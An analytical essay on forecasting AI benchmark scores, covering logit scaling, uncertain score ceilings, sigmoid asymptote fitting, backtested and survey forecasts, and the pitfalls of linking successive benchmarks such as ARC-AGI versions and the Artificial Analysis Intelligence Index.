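| 50% | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.67 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.89 | 0.69 |
| 93% | 2.59 | 3.84 | 1.25 |

For models that gain one logit a year, the error from a wrong ceiling equals about five weeks of progress at a score of 50% and fifteen months at 93%. A wrong floor causes the same problem at low scores. Ignoring a guessing score of 5% shifts the logit by 0.11 at a score of 50% and by 1.25 at 7%. When both limits are uncertain, middle scores are the most reliable, and the high scores that forecasters use to judge saturation are among the least reliable.

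Assuming too high a ceiling can also make steady progress look like a slowdown. If ability rises by one logit a year on a test with a 95% ceiling, the yearly scores might be 47.5%, 69.5%, 83.7%, 90.5% and 93.3%. A forecaster who assumes a 100% ceiling would calculate yearly gains of 0.92, 0.81, 0.62 and 0.38 logits and conclude that progress had slowed by more than half.

A ceiling that is set too low exaggerates progress near the top. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 0.46 logits if the ceiling is 100%, by 0.68 if it is 85% and by 2.82 if it is 70%. With a 70% ceiling, Fable 5's score is 115% of the maximum, so it has no logit.

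Forecasters with results for each item can avoid choosing a ceiling by dropping the faulty items and rescoring the rest. This works only if auditors choose items to check without regard to whether models solved them. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that o3 had trouble with, so dropping the faulty ones would remove many failures and few successes. Scores would rise towards 100%, while undeserved passes on unchecked problems would still count.

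## Why early scores do not reveal the upper part of the curve

An audit can show how high the scores on a benchmark could go, but many benchmarks have never been audited, and even a sound test may contain items that no model can solve for years. Some forecasters therefore estimate the upper limit by fitting an S-shaped curve to the scores, with the maximum as one of the fitted parameters. This hardly works while the scores are still low, because curves with many different maximums fit them equally well.

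The usual curve is a logistic with three parameters:

score = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here t is time in years and L is the asymptote, the level that the curve approaches and never passes. The midpoint m is the date at which the score reaches half of L and rises fastest, and k sets the speed. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters and the formula reduces to:

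score ≈ (L·e^(−km)) · e^(kt)

This is exponential growth at rate k from a starting level of L·e^(−km). Early scores can determine the rate and the starting level, but the asymptote L and the midpoint m affect only the starting level, and a lower asymptote with an earlier midpoint can produce the same one. If k is 1.5, for example, halving L and moving the midpoint about 0.46 years earlier leaves the starting level unchanged. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, because the data cannot distinguish one value of a parameter from another. John D. Cook warns in *Trying to fit a logistic curve* that the left end of a logistic curve can be statistically indistinguishable from exponential growth.

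The approximation is slightly off, and all the information about L lies in that discrepancy. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains it through the growth rate, which on a logistic curve equals k(1 − score/L). The rate starts at k and falls to zero as the score nears L. At a score of 10%, it has fallen by 10% if L is 100% and by 17% if L is 60%. To estimate L from early scores, a forecaster has to measure that difference. The paper also summarises work by Daly and colleagues, who found that early data on a sigmoid growth model are informative about k and nearly uninformative about L, and that the reverse holds after the midpoint. The same ambiguity affects trends in METR's time horizons. METR fits an exponential to them, while *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a sigmoid.

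### Two curves that agree for a year

Curve A in the next table has an asymptote of 100%, a k of 1.5 and a midpoint at year 2. Curve B has an asymptote of 60%. To match curve A's scores at years 0 and 1, it needs a k of about 1.6 and a midpoint at about year 1.5.

| Year | Curve A (L = 100%) | Curve B (L = 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 9.7% |
| 1 | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 41.4% |
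| 3 | 81.8% | 55.1% |
| 4 | 95.3% | 59.0% |

During the first year the curves differ by at most about 0.2 points. On a test of 100 items, the sampling error of a score near 10% is 3 points, so a forecaster cannot use first-year scores to tell the curves apart. Even if the scores at years 0 and 1 were exact, the test would need about 90,000 items for the mid-year gap to be twice the sampling error. At year 1.5, when curve B is already at its midpoint, the gap is 2.3 points and the sampling error on 100 items is 4.6. The forecaster learns which curve is right sometime after year 2, by which time curve B has covered more than two-thirds of its rise.

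The asymptote could be even lower than 60%. A logistic with an asymptote of 30% can also pass through the scores at years 0 and 1. At mid-year it stands at 10.5%, one percentage point above curve A, a difference well within the sampling error. It rises to 28% at year 2 and never reaches 30%.

Three exact scores would be enough to fix the three parameters of a logistic curve, but the estimate is sensitive to small errors. Suppose that successive models score 5%, 10% and 18% on a 100-item test at equal intervals. The only logistic curve through all three points has an asymptote of 50%. If the second model had solved one item fewer, the scores would be 5%, 9% and 18%, and no logistic curve would pass through them, because growth would speed up from 1.8-fold to twofold.

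Even exact early scores would not reveal the upper part of the curve unless the true curve were logistic. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-shaped curves that all grow exponentially at the same rate until each reaches half of its asymptote, and only then start to slow. Even infinitely many error-free scores from below that point could not reveal which asymptote is right. They also simulate two epidemics whose case counts match for 18 days and then diverge sharply. The epidemics differ in how two groups, one of them 90% of the population, respond to the infection.

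Benchmarks can behave the same way. Models mostly solve the easier items first, so the first two scores on Test B in the earlier example could not show that a fifth of its items were much harder than the rest.

Many forecasters avoid the problem by fixing L at 100%. Ho and colleagues do so in their formula for benchmark scores, which runs from 0% to 100%. This leaves only k and m to estimate, which makes the fit much more stable. But the uncertainty about L remains, and the forecast no longer shows it.

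Suppose a forecaster has the scores at years 0 and 1 from a test of 10,000 items and fixes L at 100%. The forecast for year 3 is 78% to 85%, allowing two standard errors on each side, but curve B passes through the same two scores and reaches 55%. A third score at mid-year would not reliably distinguish the curves, because its sampling error would be 0.3 points and the curves are 0.2 points apart. Adding more items would narrow the interval around 82% without making 82% more likely to be right. Sandberg and colleagues call this kind of result "spurious certainty".

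A fixed asymptote is reasonable when there is independent evidence for it. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of an epidemic, which cannot infect more people than the population contains. But the population size is only an upper bound, and the epidemic may stop far below it. A benchmark's 100% is also an upper bound. It is a sensible asymptote for the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, because a model has now got every private problem right. It was a much weaker assumption for the first version, in which about 40% of the problems were faulty.

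The maximum is sometimes a matter of judgement. RE-Bench, METR's test of open-ended machine-learning problems, gives a score of 1 to work that matches human experts, and models can score higher. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, set the asymptote for RE-Bench at 1.67 by averaging the highest scores that the benchmark's designers thought possible on each task. Epoch AI later averaged the task maximums listed in a forecasting survey and got 1.82. Some people who forecast RE-Bench scores in 2025 predicted scores above 1.82.

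### Fits to simulated and real data

Simulations can show how far off a fitted asymptote is likely to be, because the true asymptote is known. Sandberg and colleagues drew five points from before the midpoint of a logistic curve with an asymptote of 1, added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, and estimated the asymptote from the results. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88 when they also estimated the growth rate and 1.04 when they supplied it.

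The experiment only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that knowing more about the process gives better estimates. Before using any points, the method treated every asymptote between 0 and 2 as equally likely, so its average guess was already 1, the right answer. When the growth rate was unknown, using the five points moved the estimate away from 1. Knowing the rate reduced this bias but increased the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.19. If those figures are the spread of the 500 estimates, the typical error was about 0.18 without the growth rate and 0.19 with it, so knowing the rate would not have made a single forecast more accurate.

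More usefully, Sandberg and colleagues found that early fits tend to place the midpoint close to the present and the asymptote at about twice the current level. In one simulated epidemic, the estimated midpoint kept moving with the forecast date until the real midpoint arrived. On a benchmark, fits like these would give an asymptote near 40% when the best score is 20%, and near 80% when it is 40%. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest reading an asymptote estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth starts to slow very early.

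Forecasts in other fields have also underestimated how far growth would continue. A peer-reviewed sigmoid forecast published in July 2020 predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections. When Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was at least ten times higher. Forecasters have also predicted an imminent peak in world oil production for decades, though not always from sigmoid fits, and production has kept rising.

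Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data. They give a rule of thumb that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10%, the asymptote is uncertain by less than 20%, with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, repeats the rule but gives the confidence level as 95%.

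AI benchmarks rarely meet these conditions early on. If "within 10%" means a standard error of one-tenth of the score, a benchmark needs 100 items at a score of 50%, 900 at 10% and 1,900 at 5%. Even when the conditions hold, a fitted asymptote of 80% could correspond to a true one anywhere from about 64% to 96%, so models could plateau well short of a perfect score or come close to one.

The first condition is also circular, since nobody can tell whether the data cover half of the curve without knowing L. Modis states it in terms of the fitted curve, but he warns that fitting programs generally set the asymptote too low, so a forecaster may believe that the curve is half complete when it has barely begun. To compensate, he fits the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the fit with the highest asymptote, usually one that weights recent points heavily. Even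 so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. This was within the error he expected, as he points out, but an error of that size on a benchmark would mean forecasting a score of 82% when the actual score is 100%.

Some S-curves do forecast well from partial data. *EdgeBench* (2026) follows five models as they work on 134 tasks for 12 hours, and averages each model's progress over all the tasks. The resulting curves are logistic in the logarithm of time. The paper reports that curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the remaining 5.5 hours well. But the conditions were far better than those a benchmark forecaster faces. Averaging over many tasks gave smooth curves, and the paper found that the fit improved with more tasks. The forecast also covered less than one doubling of the elapsed time, and each curve followed a single model. A frontier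 series has few points, and each can come from a new model with a different training method.

Krakauer let the asymptote vary when he fitted curves to five frontier series with data up to December 2025. The next table shows the curve he selected for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Points in the series | Selected curve | Fitted asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | Logistic | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | Logistic | 92% |
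| HumanEval | 10 | Gompertz | 104% |
| GSM8K | 10 | Straight line | None |
| MATH | 9 | Straight line | None |

The impossible fitted asymptote of 104% is for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Krakauer reasonably reads it as a sign that the benchmark was not yet saturated, but it also shows that the data contained no information about where scores would level off. Capping the asymptote at 100% would produce a possible value without adding that information.

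The fitted asymptotes for MMLU and GPQA Diamond look more believable, partly because the scores were already so high. An asymptote close to the latest scores adds little information beyond the scores themselves. Both could reflect errors in the answer keys, as on other tests, or just where the series happened to end. Claude Fable 5 has since scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, with another model answering the questions it refused. That is about one point above the fitted asymptote, a difference that chance could explain on a test of about 200 questions. The fit was nearly right about the level, but with scores already so high, it could have been wrong by only a few points.

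### How forecasts of benchmark scores turned out

Fitted asymptotes matter less to a forecaster who only wants next year's score, and a backtest by Pimpale and colleagues gives some evidence on such forecasts. They fitted curves to older scores and compared the forecasts with newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard, including GPQA, the hardest problems in MATH and a more difficult version of MMLU. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. They measured error only on frontier models.

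The direct methods fit a logistic curve to benchmark scores, using either the release date or the computing power used in training. The two-step methods predict a general measure of capability with a straight line, then convert it into a benchmark score with a logistic curve. That measure is either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, or PC-1, a single number that summarises a model's results across many benchmarks. The table gives each method's typical error as a share of the full score, so 0.10 means 10 points, with large misses weighted more heavily than small ones.

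| Method | From release date | From training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

The direct forecast from release date, which most resembles extending a frontier series, was off by 12.5 points. That is a large error, since Pimpale and colleagues say that some test periods lasted only two months. The six methods do not include the simplest alternative, a forecast that the best score will not change, so the backtest cannot show how much any of the curves improves on it.

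The two-step methods starting from release date did better, probably because they use more data. Their logistic curve uses every model with a score, while the direct curve uses only frontier models. They still do not reveal the upper part of the curve, because all six methods fix the asymptote at 100% and the backtest is too short to show whether that is correct.

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores for January 2026. They used the Elo-based method, which came second in the backtest, because Elo ratings were publicly available for almost all leading models. They made separate forecasts for models in a simple harness and models in the best published harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified, the two forecasts were 54% and 87%. The difference in harness causes this gap, which is much larger than the typical error in the backtest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, solved about 33% of the problems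 in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

A second set of forecasts comes from a survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025. Epoch AI's review covers 421 respondents, most of whom came through the site's newsletter and posts on X. Most claimed some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were more bullish about AI than most people. The next table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with those of Pimpale and colleagues for January 2026. The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 where the survey listed them.

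| Benchmark | Starting score | Curve-based forecast | Median survey forecast | Best score reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | None | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | None | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |

The survey medians were almost exact on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 too low on OSWorld and 20 too low on Cybench. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, and Cybench uses problems from professional hacking competitions. Over the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the typical error was about 12 points, with large misses counted more heavily, as in the backtest. This figure and the backtest's come from different benchmarks and periods, but they give a rough idea of the accuracy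 to expect from a forecast of a year or less.

Errors in points understate the miss on SWE-bench Verified because its scores were closer to the maximum. In logits, respondents forecast a gain of 1.06 and models gained 0.51. On OSWorld, they forecast 1.53 and models gained 2.10. The two misses are about the same size in logits, although the miss was 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 13 on OSWorld. The miss on Cybench is still the largest, with a forecast gain of 1.11 logits and an actual gain of 2.14.

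The forecasts' success on FrontierMath was partly luck. Forecasts made before o3's result had a median about 30% too low, and those made afterwards had a median about 10% too high. The starting score of 24% also came from OpenAI's own test of o3, but Epoch AI's tests decided the outcome, and o3's best score on those was 18.7%. On Epoch AI's tests alone, the score rose from 18.7% to 40.7%.

The review's author had expected a score clearly above 50%, and in hindsight thought even a forecast of 75% would not have been unreasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could do graduate mathematics should have solved about three-quarters. He attributes his mistake to the difficulty labels and to giving o3's sudden jump too much weight. Another reason, according to the 2026 audit, is that faulty problems limited the effective ceiling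 of that version to about 57%.

On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents argued that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve, so they forecast scores near 90%, where they expected the benchmark to saturate. Those forecasts were too high, as was the curve-based forecast of 87%. Scores had stopped at about 80%, but Epoch AI's reviewer doubted that faulty problems were the reason, because the models together had already solved 87% of the problems at least once. Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, which supports his view even if memorised solutions account for part of the score.

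Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that the best score would pass 90% in March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The best score was still 80.9% in February, and Claude Mythos Preview took it past 90% within a few months of the estimated date. Their forecast score for January was six points too high, but the forecast date was about right, because the best score rises in steps while the fitted curve is smooth. The interval depends on fixing the asymptote L at 100%. If L were 85%, the score would never reach 90%, and the method gives that outcome no probability.

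Both groups forecast Cybench poorly. Epoch AI's reviewer gives two likely reasons, based on written explanations from a few dozen respondents. Some argued only that the benchmark was hard, without extending the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, since these might suggest that their models were dangerous. But Pimpale and colleagues did extend a trend, and their forecast was still 16 points too low. They had warned that their method ignored a new way of improving models by letting them use more computation while they answer. Faster progress from that source would explain the errors on Cybench and RE-Bench, but not the one on SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast was too high.

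An interval that reflects the real uncertainty can be wide, as in the forecast for RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues fitted a curve to scores from only eight models and estimated that models would match human experts, a score of 1, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models passed that score before the end of 2025, within the interval but close to its early end. The survey respondents did much better, with a median forecast of 1.1 against a final score of 1.13, although that score covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks.

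OSWorld scores are the hardest to compare with the forecasts because the benchmark's designers keep changing it. An update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, which can change. Changes in the test may therefore explain part of the 13-point forecast error.

Many respondents also gave an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained it, ranging from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. The overall rate is very close to 80%, but it is limited evidence of good calibration because all the respondents on a benchmark were predicting the same outcome, which makes the 684 intervals closer to five tests. Respondents who gave intervals may also be better forecasters than those who didn't.

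The survey's worst forecast of growth was for revenue, which has no maximum. The median respondent expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the actual figure. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI's reviewer thinks this explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold from the up-to-date starting figure of $6.4 billion.

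The comparison makes benchmark forecasts look somewhat better than they are, because the maximum score limits how wrong they can be. Cybench started at 35%, so its score could not have tripled.

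## Joining successive benchmarks into one trend

When a benchmark saturates, a forecaster can continue the trend only by moving to a harder test. Scores on the two tests have no common unit, so the forecaster needs a way to join them. One way is to chart the benchmarks side by side against human performance. Another is to treat the dates on which benchmarks saturated as a series. A third, and the only one of these that puts the scores on one scale, is to link the tests through models evaluated on both.

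### Comparing each test with human performance

A side-by-side chart plots each model's score as a percentage of the human score on the same test. It shows when models overtook people on each test without converting scores between tests. But reading the lines as a single trend assumes that 100% represents the same ability on every test, which is false if members of the public set the baseline on one test and specialists on another.

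Even a single test can have more than one human level. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it, and models score higher the closer they get to it.

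OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, presumably because many testers needed more actions than the median or left levels unfinished. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's preferred settings. That is 38% of human level if human level means a perfect score, or 80% if it means the average tester's score.

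### Saturation dates as a series

Forecasters who use saturation dates record when the best score on each benchmark passed some threshold, then extrapolate from those dates. Krakauer treats a benchmark as no longer separating models once scores exceed 90%. With a 95% threshold, he would have forecast that MMLU and GPQA Diamond would never saturate, because his fitted curves for both level off below that score. OpenAI has since reported 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra on GPQA Diamond.

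The method also assumes that each test is harder than the last by the same amount. Suppose ability rises by one logit a year, the second test saturates two logits above the first, and the third saturates one logit above the second. The gaps between the saturation dates are then two years and one year. Progress seems to have doubled in speed only because the designers chose a smaller step in difficulty for the third test.

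Recent tests cause another problem, because only those that saturated quickly have a saturation date so far. Suppose tests always take between one and five years to saturate, with every duration in that range equally likely. Among tests released two years ago, those that have already saturated took 1.5 years on average. A forecaster who compares them with older tests, which took three years on average, will again see a doubling of speed that never happened. Forecasters can avoid this error by counting each unsaturated test as having lasted at least two years, as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive when a study ends.

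Some dates are also missing because developers stop running old tests on new models. Krakauer's table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks is only 42% full, partly for this reason and partly because the newer benchmarks did not exist when the early models came out.

### Linking two tests through shared models

If several models have taken both tests, the difference between their logits on the old test and the new one estimates how much harder the new one is. The next table shows an example with three models.

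| Model | Old test | New test | Old logit | New logit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 1.39 | −2.94 | 4.33 |
| B | 90% | 12% | 2.20 | −1.99 | 4.19 |
| C | 95% | 27% | 2.94 | −0.99 | 3.94 |

The average gap is 4.15 logits, so the forecaster places a later model on the old scale by adding 4.15 to its logit on the new test. A model that scores 50% on the new test has a logit of 0 there and 4.15 on the old scale, which corresponds to about 98.5% on the old test.

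This calculation assumes that one ability determines the scores on both tests and that both scores follow logistic curves with the same slope. If so, the three gaps should be equal apart from chance. With 100 items on each test, each gap has a standard error of about 0.5, so the decrease from 4.33 to 3.94 could easily be chance.

The result also depends on the old test's effective ceiling. If faulty items limit the old test to 97%, the gaps become 4.49, 4.55 and 4.86, and the average rises to 4.63. Nearly two-thirds of that increase comes from Model C, whose score of 95% is then two points below the maximum. For models that gain one logit a year, the change in the average equals almost six months of progress. A ceiling of 98% would make all three gaps nearly equal, at about 4.4, but the chance errors are too large for a forecaster to infer the ceiling from how closely the gaps agree.

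Lucky guesses on the new test have a similar effect. If a model that knows nothing would score 2% on it, the average gap rises by 0.26 even if the old test is perfect. A forecaster who ignores both problems underestimates how much harder the new test is, and therefore underestimates later progress.

Linking two benchmarks depends on the top of the old benchmark's curve and the bottom of the new one's, where scores are least informative about ability. Epoch AI, whose capability index applies a similar idea to about 40 benchmarks at once, notes that models now pass quickly through the more informative middle.

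A new test closer in difficulty to the old one would give a more precise link. When the tests are 4.15 logits apart, the most informative model scores about 89% on the old test and 11% on the new one. With 100 items per test, the gap between its two scores, measured in logits, has a standard error of 0.45. When the tests are two logits apart, the most informative model scores 73% and 27%, and the standard error falls to 0.32. The harder test therefore needs about twice as many shared models for equal precision. Designers still have a good reason to make the new test harder, since it will take longer to saturate.

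### How link errors add up

In the example with 100-item tests, the average gap has a standard error of about 0.3 logits. A forecaster who joins six successive tests must estimate five such gaps. If the errors in these estimates are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard error of the whole chain is 0.3 × √5, or about 0.67 logits.

This error matters less for estimating the long-run average rate of progress than for judging whether progress has sped up. Suppose the six tests cover ten years, in which ability rises by ten logits. An error of 0.67 logits changes the estimated average rate by only about 7%, but an error of 0.3 logits in a single link changes the estimated gain for the year containing that link by 30%. An apparent acceleration when forecasters switch tests is therefore weak evidence that progress sped up. Gains measured within one test avoid the problem, since going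 from 27% to 50% on the new test is a gain of 0.99 logits regardless of how that test is linked to the old one.

Errors in the same direction add up across links. If every old test in the chain has a ceiling of 97% and the forecaster assumes 100% each time, five links like the one above are too small by 2.4 logits in total, and using tests with more items doesn't reduce this error.

### What educational testing requires

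Examination boards have long had to compare scores from different versions of a test. Specialists call a link between two tests "equating" only if it makes their scores interchangeable. The tests must measure the same skill with about the same reliability, and the conversion between them must be the same for every group of test-takers. Converting a score to the other test and back must also return the original score.

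Successive AI benchmarks rarely meet these conditions, because the old test is unreliable for the leading models and the new one is unreliable for weaker models. A logit gap between the tests converts scores in either direction, but a regression that predicts new scores from old ones gives a different conversion from one that predicts old scores from new ones.

Two benchmarks can also measure different skills. Krakauer found a correlation of 0.04 between scores on HumanEval's programming problems and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models tested on both may be so similar in ability that random variation in their scores hides a real relationship, but they would be a poor basis for linking the two benchmarks either way.

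A forecaster can test whether the same conversion works for every group of models by calculating the gap between the two tests separately for each developer's models, for example. If the gaps differ by more than chance would explain, no single number can convert scores for all the groups. The forecaster can still predict roughly how a typical model would do on the other test, but that is not enough for a precise trend.

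Examination boards also repeat some questions from the old test in the new one, usually spread over its topics and difficulties. These anchor items show how much of a change in scores comes from the test-takers rather than the test. They would be useful in AI benchmarks, but old questions may have leaked into training data, and designers usually want to remove the easy ones. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its knowledge test AA-Omniscience, for example, it removed saturated and public questions. It also adopted a "hard subset" of the physics benchmark CritPt v2, which keeps 40 of the 70 questions.

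### Choosing items that current models fail

Designers who want a test to last often keep only the items that leading models get wrong. Some of those failures are bad luck, so the same models will score higher on a later run without having improved.

Suppose designers write 1,000 candidate items. The best model always solves 400, never solves another 400 and solves the remaining 200 half of the time. The designers run the model once and keep the roughly 500 items it fails, about 100 of which it solves half of the time. The model's score on the new test is 0% by construction, but a second run would score about 10%. An equally able model from another developer would probably score higher still, because it has different weaknesses.

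This selection distorts links as well. Suppose the designers had used models A, B and C to choose the new test's items, and these models would have scored 10%, 20% and 35% on similar items chosen without them. With those scores, the average gap would be 3.58 logits instead of 4.15, so the forecaster would overestimate the new test's difficulty by 0.57 logits and credit every later model with that much extra progress. Ignoring a ceiling of 97% causes an error of 0.48 logits in the opposite direction, but the two errors have different causes, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

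Running the three models again would remove the effect of bad luck, but the test would still be built around their particular weaknesses. Models that the designers did not use to choose items are a safer link between the tests.

### ARC-AGI versions 1 to 3

ARC-AGI-3 is hard to join to the first two versions of ARC-AGI in one trend, because it changes both the tasks and the score. ARC Prize built all three versions to measure the gap between current AI and a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The first two versions used coloured-grid puzzles, but ARC-AGI-3 uses games that test whether a model can explore, choose goals and plan. It also changes the score from the share of puzzles solved to a measure of how few actions the model needs.

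Five models in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra have scores on both of the first two versions, with 97.5% or 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and between 89.2% and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The gap between a model's two scores ranges from 1.15 logits for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.07 for Claude Fable 5, and about half a logit of that spread comes from a one-point difference on ARC-AGI-1. Both tests are too close to saturation for these scores to link them well.

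The link from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 is much worse. The next table uses scores from the same launch table and from ARC Prize. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses and published both results on one day in September 2026.

| Model | Harness on ARC-AGI-3 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 92.5% | 7.8% | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 90.4% | 30.2% | 3.1 |
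| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 95.0% | 62.7% | 2.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 95.0% | 99.9% | −4.0 |

ARC-AGI-3 looks 2.4 to 5.0 logits harder than ARC-AGI-2 with the Standard harness, but four logits easier with the Provider Adapter. The two tests probably reward different skills, since GPT-5.6 Sol beats Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2 but gets only about a quarter of Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3. Logits are only a rough measure here because they are based on the ratio of successes to failures, and a score based on the number of actions is not such a ratio.

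In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

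OpenAI had argued for this kind of harness in July. It found that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its argument that these settings match how people use its models is reasonable. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as treating every provider's models alike.

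A forecaster can use either harness but should not mix them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own launch coverage, although the scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large increase.

Subtracting a fixed harness effect would not solve the problem either. The better settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 1.4 logits on the public games, while switching harness raised Astra's by 3.7 logits at maximum reasoning effort on the unpublished ones. Saturation dates also depend on the harness, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 passed 90% in September 2026 with one harness and had not done so with the other. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes both kinds of result, so a frontier series that takes the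 highest score will combine them.

### An index that replaces its own tests

Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, combines several benchmarks into a weighted average called the Intelligence Index. When leading models do too well on a component, the company replaces it with a harder one. This keeps the index from saturating for long, but scores can shift sharply when the version changes. According to VentureBeat, the top models scored 73 on version 3 and 50 or below on version 4, which came out in January 2026. By early September the best score had risen to 65.7. It then dropped to 53 on version 4.3 and stood at 58 when version 5 came out in October. A single trend line through these scores would suggest that AI became less capable during 2026.

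The drop varies by model, as the next table shows. The older scores come from OpenAI's launch table and the newer ones from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | −14 |

Astra scored 4.5 points below Claude Fable 5.1 on the old version and matched it on the new one. A forecaster who added the average drop of about 12 points to Astra's new score would estimate 65 on the old version, but its actual score was 61.

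Astra's lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed even more, although the models themselves had not changed. The lead was 0.3 points on version 4.1.1. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis reported a lead of 4 points on version 4.2, and its *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), published five days later, reported 6 points on version 4.3. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a new set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands, contributes 1.9 points of the final lead, since Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on it by 19.2 points and it has a weight of 10%. A harder set of tasks can reveal a real difference that the old one hid, so the 6-point lead may well be the better measure, but a forecaster could mistake the change from 0.3 to 6 for sudden progress.

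Version 5 then raised Astra's score to 57. Costs, like scores, are not comparable across versions. Astra cost $3.26 per task on version 4.3, while Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists $6.24 on the newer index.

Linking the versions through shared benchmarks would not work for long. Artificial Analysis listed nine benchmarks in version 4.1 in June 2026, but by the end of October it had removed five and replaced the other four with new versions or harder selections. Even small revisions can move scores. In August, Artificial Analysis changed the AI models that grade answers on three of the tests and updated a fourth. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

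Artificial Analysis recognises in its notes that scores from different versions may not be comparable. With the August revision, it restated all its published scores using the same method. In September it explained that it had held back changes to keep the index stable through several major model launches. It also freezes a model's rating on AA-Briefcase, its test of office work, when the model joins the index. It converts the rating into a score between 0 and 1, and may change the conversion as models improve. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, who republishes the scores, records the date of each copy and warns that differences between versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

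In June, Artificial Analysis described the Intelligence Index as a measure for "tracking AI progress". When it launched version 5, it described the index as a measure of tasks that reflect real-world use today, and introduced a separate Progress Index to follow capability over time "on one continuous scale". For the Intelligence Index, restated scores from a single version are the safest basis for a trend, but tests chosen to separate the newest models are a poor measure of how much the older ones differed.

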